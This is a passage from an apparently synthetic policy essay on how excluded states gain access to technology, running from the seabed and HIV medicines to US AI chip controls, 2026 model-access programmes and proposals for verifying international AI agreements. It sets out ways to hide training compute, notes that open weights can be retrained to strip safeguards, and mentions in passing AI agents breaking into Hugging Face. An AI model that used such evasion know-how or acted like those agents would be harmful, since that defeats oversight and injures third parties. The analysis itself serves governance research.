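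Neither text was binding, so from 1978 developing countries sought a binding code of conduct on technology transfer in negotiations at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). A typical dispute concerned licence terms. A company that licensed a machine design to a factory in Peru might forbid the factory to export, make it buy parts only from the company, and require it to hand over any improvements for free. Developing countries wanted a binding ban on such terms if they harmed development. Western governments would accept only voluntary guidelines, and objected only to terms that restricted competition.

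The last full negotiating session ended without agreement in 1985. By then the developing countries' position was much weaker. Producers of other commodities had failed to copy the oil exporters, and many governments were deep in debt and competing for the foreign investment they had wanted to regulate. The technology also belonged to companies, which could decline to license it in a country whose rules they disliked.

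### The seabed

Developing countries came closest to a binding right to technology in the case of deep-seabed mining. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, a legal principle under which a resource belongs to all states and its benefits must be shared. Parts of the seabed are covered with potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, which made it seem worth sharing. In 1970 the General Assembly endorsed Pardo's principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

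The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982, turned the principle into a system for mining:

1. A company backed by its government proposes an area large enough for two mines and hands over its survey data.
2. An International Seabed Authority gives the company a contract for one part and reserves the other.
3. The Authority's own mining company, called the Enterprise, or a developing country can mine the reserved part.
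4. If the Enterprise or that country can't buy suitable mining technology on the open market on reasonable terms, the first company must supply its own at a fair commercial price.

The fourth step was a forced sale, and it applied to every contract signed until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A company also couldn't use another firm's special equipment unless that firm promised to supply the Enterprise too.

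The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea passed by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, and the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained. Ronald Reagan objected to the forced sale of technology, limits on production, and a rule that could let other countries amend the system without American consent. The convention would have cost American companies almost nothing at first, since nobody was mining the seabed commercially, and his administration worried more about the precedent for other technologies.

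The industrial countries also had an alternative to the convention, because several licensed seabed exploration under their own laws, and in 1984 eight of them agreed to respect one another's sites. Metal prices fell, so their companies could wait to start mining. The developing countries could have brought the convention into force alone, but they would then have had to pay for an Authority with no mining companies and few rich members. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General opened talks on changing the terms.

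The July 1994 agreement states that the article on compulsory technology transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise must buy technology on the open market or find a partner. If it can't, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate, with due protection for intellectual property. The agreement also removed the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. The General Assembly approved it by 121 votes to none, and most industrial countries then joined the convention, but the United States never has.

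The developing countries kept the common heritage principle, the reserved areas and a duty on companies to train their citizens. But the reserved areas have not always given them much control. Nauru and Tonga had no mining firms of their own, so they sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian company there.

A treaty that made AI companies share their models would face the same difficulty. It could bind only the governments that joined, and those with the models would have the least reason to join.

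### Medicines and the Doha Declaration

Developing countries had more success in gaining access to medicines. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required members to grant 20-year patents on drugs, though poorer countries had more time to comply. In February 2001, when HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient a year in rich countries, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to Médecins Sans Frontières for $350. Thirty-nine drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would have allowed cheaper imports, but they dropped the case that April after public anger.

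In November 2001, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that any member may decide for itself what counts as a national emergency. They also confirmed that any member may issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues later found 176 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or considered using compulsory licences or similar exceptions.

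At least four things could explain the difference from the seabed. First, the governments asking about medicines had bargaining power, because rich countries needed their consent to start a new round of trade negotiations at Doha. Second, the cost to the drug companies was small, because Africa accounted for only about 1 per cent of world drug sales. Third, everyone recognised that there was an emergency. Fourth, the United States had itself threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic after the anthrax attacks that autumn.

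The fourth explanation gets less attention but may matter most for AI. A patent makes the invention public, and Indian companies already knew how to make the drugs, so they needed only legal permission. Countries without drug factories gained much less. In 2003 the WTO let them import generics made under a compulsory licence abroad, but by 2020 only Rwanda had done so, buying one HIV medicine from Canada.

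Covid-19 is a useful test of the emergency explanation. India and South Africa asked for a broad suspension of intellectual property rules in October 2020. The WTO agreed to a narrower one, for vaccines, in June 2022, after the worst of the shortage was over. The emergency was larger than in 2001, but patents were only part of the problem, because companies kept much of the manufacturing know-how for the newest vaccines secret. Advanced chips are more like those vaccines than like HIV pills, because a government could suspend every patent on an Nvidia chip and still have no factory able to make it.

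### American controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises these first rules. BIS said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make chips "critical for military advantage". The policy has since changed direction several times.

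| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks Nvidia's best chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia sells slower versions, and Chinese firms order over $5 billion of chips |
| October 2023 | Blocks the slower versions and requires licences for 43 more countries | Nvidia designs the H20 to fit the new limits, and more Chinese firms rent chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking tool | Chinese firms build up stocks |
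| January to May 2025 | Announces worldwide caps in the "diffusion rule", then drops them | BIS promises a replacement |
| April to August 2025 | Blocks the H20, then allows it | China reportedly relaxes its mineral controls |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers | BIS moves to case-by-case licensing |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing and adds licences for more countries | Cloud companies must check who owns their customers |

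In AI, the H20 decision is the closest an excluded country has come to winning access. China withheld something the United States needed and reportedly got the chips in exchange. But it gained no right to the chips, and Washington could stop the sales again.

### The rules of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the best chips could rent them in Malaysia. American export rules covered goods, software and technology, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity did not count as any of these, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

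BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, saying that remote computing in third countries must not become a way round the restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a company.

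The rule scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. BIS counts data centres that share work as one, but a company could apparently still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres.

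To reduce smuggling, BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters, if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The licence requirement applies to Singapore although it had signed Pax Silica as a trusted partner eleven months earlier.

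BIS also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This claim surprised the industry, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Whether or not a court would uphold it, customers abroad can't plan around rules that BIS reinterprets three years later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same BIS document formally cancelled the diffusion rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

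### What the controls did to China and Russia

The controls have left China with less computing power than it wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes an expert who estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of Nvidia's slower H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. China's small share of the world's AI chips is consistent with this. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of American ones, so the controls have affected costs much more visibly than model performance.

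*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. It describes how SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used older machines to make chips that Washington had meant to keep out of China's reach, and how Huawei is building a huge centre to develop chipmaking equipment. Even better evidence came in 2025, when Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, which a government would be unlikely to do if it only wanted access.

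*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that American controls reduced American chip exports while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose, which suggests that China bought tools elsewhere to make more of its own chips. But China had set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, perhaps more slowly. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. The controls probably leave China with fewer chips now but a stronger chip industry in the long run. Which effect matters more depends on whether the next few years of AI development are decisive.

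Russia had less of a chip industry to build on. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) finds that American controls imposed in 2014 made US firms less likely to sell the targeted goods to Russia, but it doesn't show what Russia bought from others. After the 2022 invasion, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped producing Russian-designed processors, and no Russian factory could replace it, so Russia turned to middlemen. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russian imports of goods useful in battle were only about a tenth below their pre-war level. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese sellers raised their prices for controlled goods by almost 90 per cent for Russian buyers and by about 9 per cent for others. The controls have mainly made these goods more expensive for Russia, and have not led to a Russian company comparable to Huawei.

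### When excluded states gain access

| Case | What the excluded side could offer or withhold | Cost to the holder | Could the excluded side make it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under CoCom | A little trade | High, because of military use | Older versions | Smuggling, theft and some licensed sales |
| UNCTAD code | UN votes | High for companies | Seldom | No code |
| Seabed technology | UN votes | Low, but a feared precedent | No | Forced sale agreed in 1982, cancelled in 1994 |
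| HIV medicines, 2001 | Consent to trade talks | Low | Yes, in India and Brazil | A lasting legal right |
| Nuclear trade with India, 2008 | Partnership and a market | Moderate | Largely | An exception for one country |
| H20 chips for China, 2025 | Critical minerals | Moderate | Partly | Sales, which Washington can stop |

Large majorities at the UN were not enough to secure access in any of these cases. The countries that gained legal access had something the holder wanted. Most of them could already make a version of the technology themselves, so they were among the countries that needed access least. The poorest countries gained most in the case of medicines, which other developing countries manufactured for them.

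Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and these six are the famous ones, which may not be typical. Several possible causes were also present in the same cases. India in 2008 had both bargaining power and its own reactors, so its case can't show which of them persuaded the suppliers. The medicines case had nearly every advantage, and it is the only one in which poor countries won a lasting general right.

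## Ways to distribute access to frontier AI, and their risks

Officials use the term "sharing AI" for several different arrangements. A country may get access to frontier AI that its supplier cannot take back, just as no drug company could take back Indian-made HIV pills once patients in Africa had them. Or it may get a service that the supplier can stop within a day.

| What the leader shares | What the receiver gains | What the leader can take back | What misuse becomes possible |
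|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A model it can run, study and retrain | Nothing, though it can withhold the next version | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards |
| Hosted use over the internet | The best model, with no data centre to build | Everything, within hours | Whatever gets past the provider's monitoring |
| Computing power | The means to train and run its own models | Rented time at once, delivered chips hardly at all | Military or criminal work the supplier can't see |
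| A place in a joint laboratory | Skills, and a say in what the laboratory builds | The place, but not what its scientists have learned | Theft by insiders |
| Profits or discoveries | Money, medicines, scientific results | Future payments | Very little |
| A seat in rule-making | Influence over standards and limits | The seat | None directly, though members may block safety rules |

A country often needs more than one of these. Published weights, for example, are useless without chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips to run. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, and would cost about $500,000 to $800,000 at $30,000 to $50,000 per installed chip. A ministry could afford that, but a service for millions of citizens would need far more chips.

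### Why nobody can recall a released model

When a developer hosts its own model, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can refuse a request, close a suspicious account or fix a flaw for all users at once. It can't do any of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. The new owner can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer may never find out. If testers discover a year later that the model gives real help to people planning a biological attack, the developer can delete its own copy but not the others.

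A company can publish a model's weights after first withholding them, but it can't recall them once they are published. This is a good reason to test first and release late. It is a weaker reason never to release, because a competitor may publish a similar model anyway. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly four to seven months, so withholding a model mostly gives defenders time to prepare.

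Hosting is the safest way to share AI because the provider keeps control and can cut off a user such as a terrorist. Critics of an AI monopoly object to this control, which leaves receivers dependent on the provider. The provider could also cut off a hospital in a country its government dislikes. According to Anthropic, the order that cut off its foreign customers in June 2026 gave no specific details of the security concern.

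Some arrangements reduce this dependence without ending it. A supplier could host its newest model and publish the weights of last year's, so a customer it cut off could still use the older, worse model. It could also install the newest model in the customer's country on sealed servers that don't reveal the weights. But if the supplier wants to be able to stop misuse, the servers have to contact it periodically, which would also let the supplier switch them off.

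### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the models best at finding software flaws, since attackers could use them as easily as defenders. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model through a closed programme, Project Glasswing, and expanded access to roughly 200 around the start of June, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The participants were in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites the trade publication CyberScoop. Canada's government gained access through its cybersecurity centre. BetaKit pointed out that Canada was now "reliant on the will of a US company" while planning sovereign AI.

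The order of 12 June showed that such customers also depend on the US government. It did not mention Mythos Preview, so some Glasswing participants kept their access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing, but learned after the order that it could not.

Two weeks later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable until July. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the riskier version returned first. Washington evidently based access more on who the users were than on which model they would use. Restricting access by nationality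 is hard, however, because American companies' internal software might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models that refuse fewer risky tasks. OpenAI said it wanted to reach "trusted defenders everywhere before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale", according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad.

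By November OpenAI had given ENISA, NATO's communications agency, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland access to its models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have fixed all four. OpenAI gave ENISA a second supplier, but it was also American, and ENISA had access only because Washington had not restricted OpenAI in the same way.

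Excluded countries get some benefit from these programmes. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and a router owner in Nairobi can install the same fixes as one in Warsaw. But Polish officials are unlikely to check software that only a Kenyan bank uses, so the bank would have to look for flaws itself, with a weaker model.

The foreign governments to which Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have given access are American allies or partners. They include Ukraine, which OpenAI offered access in September to protect civilian infrastructure. A Russian official could fairly complain that an American company was helping one side in a war. OpenAI justifies the offer by saying that Ukrainian defenders face constant Russian cyberattacks and that Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

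Tight restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A security company executive told ITPro that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models to respond when OpenAI's agents broke in that July. He thought Daybreak Blue would solve this problem.

### How Europe responded

The European Commission objected to how Washington treated its partners, but did not dispute that it could restrict dangerous models. The Commission's main demand is in the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the Commission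 acknowledged in a July action plan that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and often decide who gets them through opaque processes.

European researchers disagree about how Europe should secure access to frontier AI. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe has to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to data centre investments and backed by trade threats. The threats would matter more than the contracts, because Anthropic was obeying its government in June and a contract with the company alone would not have kept its models available.

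Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against relying on open-weight models as a fallback, because companies may stop publishing them. He wants several European providers. European companies seem less worried. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most still prioritise performance over independence and keep buying American AI and cloud services.

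### A CERN for AI

Some proposals would give many states a share in AI through a new institution. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members jointly pay for machines that no university could afford. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a laboratory that would share its results with the world.

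*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three versions of a shared laboratory. The first would train frontier models, the second would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and the third would study how to make AI safe and controllable. Only the first could end a national monopoly, and only if it kept up with the leading companies and gave its members real use of its models. It would probably have to buy American-designed chips.

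CERN's founding convention requires it to make its research results public and forbids military work. A frontier AI laboratory run jointly by several countries couldn't safely publish everything, so its members would have to decide who could use each model and whether to share the weights or provide only hosted access. A country can also lose access to a joint laboratory. CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in its experiments.

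### An IAEA for AI

An agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect AI projects instead of running one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises Haydn Belfield's proposal to combine national regulation based on computing power, an international inspection agency, an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies.

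If one country had the only frontier AI, an inspection agency could check that the country followed agreed rules, but inspection alone wouldn't give other countries access. The chip agreement could spread access if it gave countries that accepted inspection a firm right to buy chips. The allied project could instead concentrate access.

### A single world laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, openly propose an international monopoly. They want one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, to be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. It would work roughly like this:

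1. Governments sign a treaty that bans all other training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.
2. Cloud companies block larger runs, and members check one another's enforcement.
3. Members restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules.
4. The facility tries to build models that it can prove safe, and stops if it can't.
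5. Members share the benefits, starting with discoveries such as new medicines.

It makes sense to share discoveries first, because giving one to another country costs almost nothing and is less risky than giving away a model. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that wide participation conflicts with security. They suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. A small member would then be in much the same position as a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

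MAGIC would end the race between countries if the ban held, but a government that seized its only site would have the world's only frontier AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had tried to avoid a similar danger by spreading nuclear plants across several countries. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, which would reduce the danger but make secrets harder to keep. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban, which seems the hardest part of the plan.

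### Sharing the money

States could also share the profits from AI rather than the technology itself. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the threshold were 1 per cent of world output, a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion in annual profit, which no company has ever done.

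The promise is attractive because it is easy to make now. Enforcing it would be much harder, because a company that rich, or the government that controlled it, might be able to ignore the countries it owed. The money could pay for schools or hospitals in countries that lost jobs to AI, but it wouldn't give them their own model or stop anyone from switching off the one they rented.

### What inspectors would have to check

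Most plans that limit AI need verification, which means checking that everyone follows the rules. Verification could help with sharing too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, point out that if the United States could check how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. They divide the job into four checks:

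1. Developers trained their declared models in the way they reported.
2. Those models pass whatever tests the agreement requires.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Checking reports of training runs is harder than collecting them. Ansari finds that Britain, the EU and the United States have all relied on companies' own figures for computing power, with no independent way to confirm them. One test could use the copies of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during training. An inspector would pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training on trusted computers, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Ansari judges that this method still needs research.

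Inspectors could check a data centre for undeclared work by adding up its chip-hours, much as nuclear inspectors add up plutonium. A centre running 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in training, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors who could measure the centre's work only to within 10 per cent might therefore miss an entire forbidden run of that size.

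Better instruments would help, but most don't exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record data-centre traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the device is only a schematic design so far. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power and network use has reached 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

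| Method | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now |
| Power records and cloud billing | Usable now, for rough checks |
| Registers of chips | Near-term |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term, for under $1 million over several years |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

Baker and colleagues add three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but they work only if somebody is willing to talk or lies unconvincingly. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

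### Finding hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden data centres is likely to fail first. Inspectors can watch chips they know about and track new ones because few factories make them, but a small hidden site looks like any other building. The table combines their account with the time each site would need to perform 10^24 operations at the speed assumed above.

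| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What a satellite would see | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-conditioning like a hospital's or supermarket's | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them. They caution that this figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

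Even the larger figure probably overstates what a cheat could achieve, because big sites are hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could in principle train a model on 100,000 chips under the sea, but the machines need constant hands-on repair. Repairs would be much easier at an underground site, such as a mine. A finished underground site might be easier to detect than an underwater one, but its construction would be easier to hide because the builders could pass it off as ordinary mining.

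The feasibility of an agreement therefore depends heavily on its limit for training compute. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 H100s almost ten months, so exceeding that limit in secret would be very difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest limit, 10^24, which a container of 100 such chips could exceed in the same time.

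A high ceiling on training compute won't stay safe for ever. If computing needs keep falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. By Ansari's figures, built-in meters would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest governments need to start work on verification before a crisis.

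*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. This is sound advice for new chips, but existing ones are harder to account for. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

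Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless an authority abroad regularly renews their licence. Such chips would make cheating much harder, but whoever issued the licences could shut down AI across an entire country. Putin's fear of someone pressing a button would apply to data centres as well as to rented models. Ansari thinks many states would find this unacceptable, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to divide the power among several governments. If every government had to approve a shutdown, a country that cheated could veto its own punishment, as Baruch feared in 1946. Requiring only a majority would prevent that, but the majority could then shut down a country that had broken no rule.
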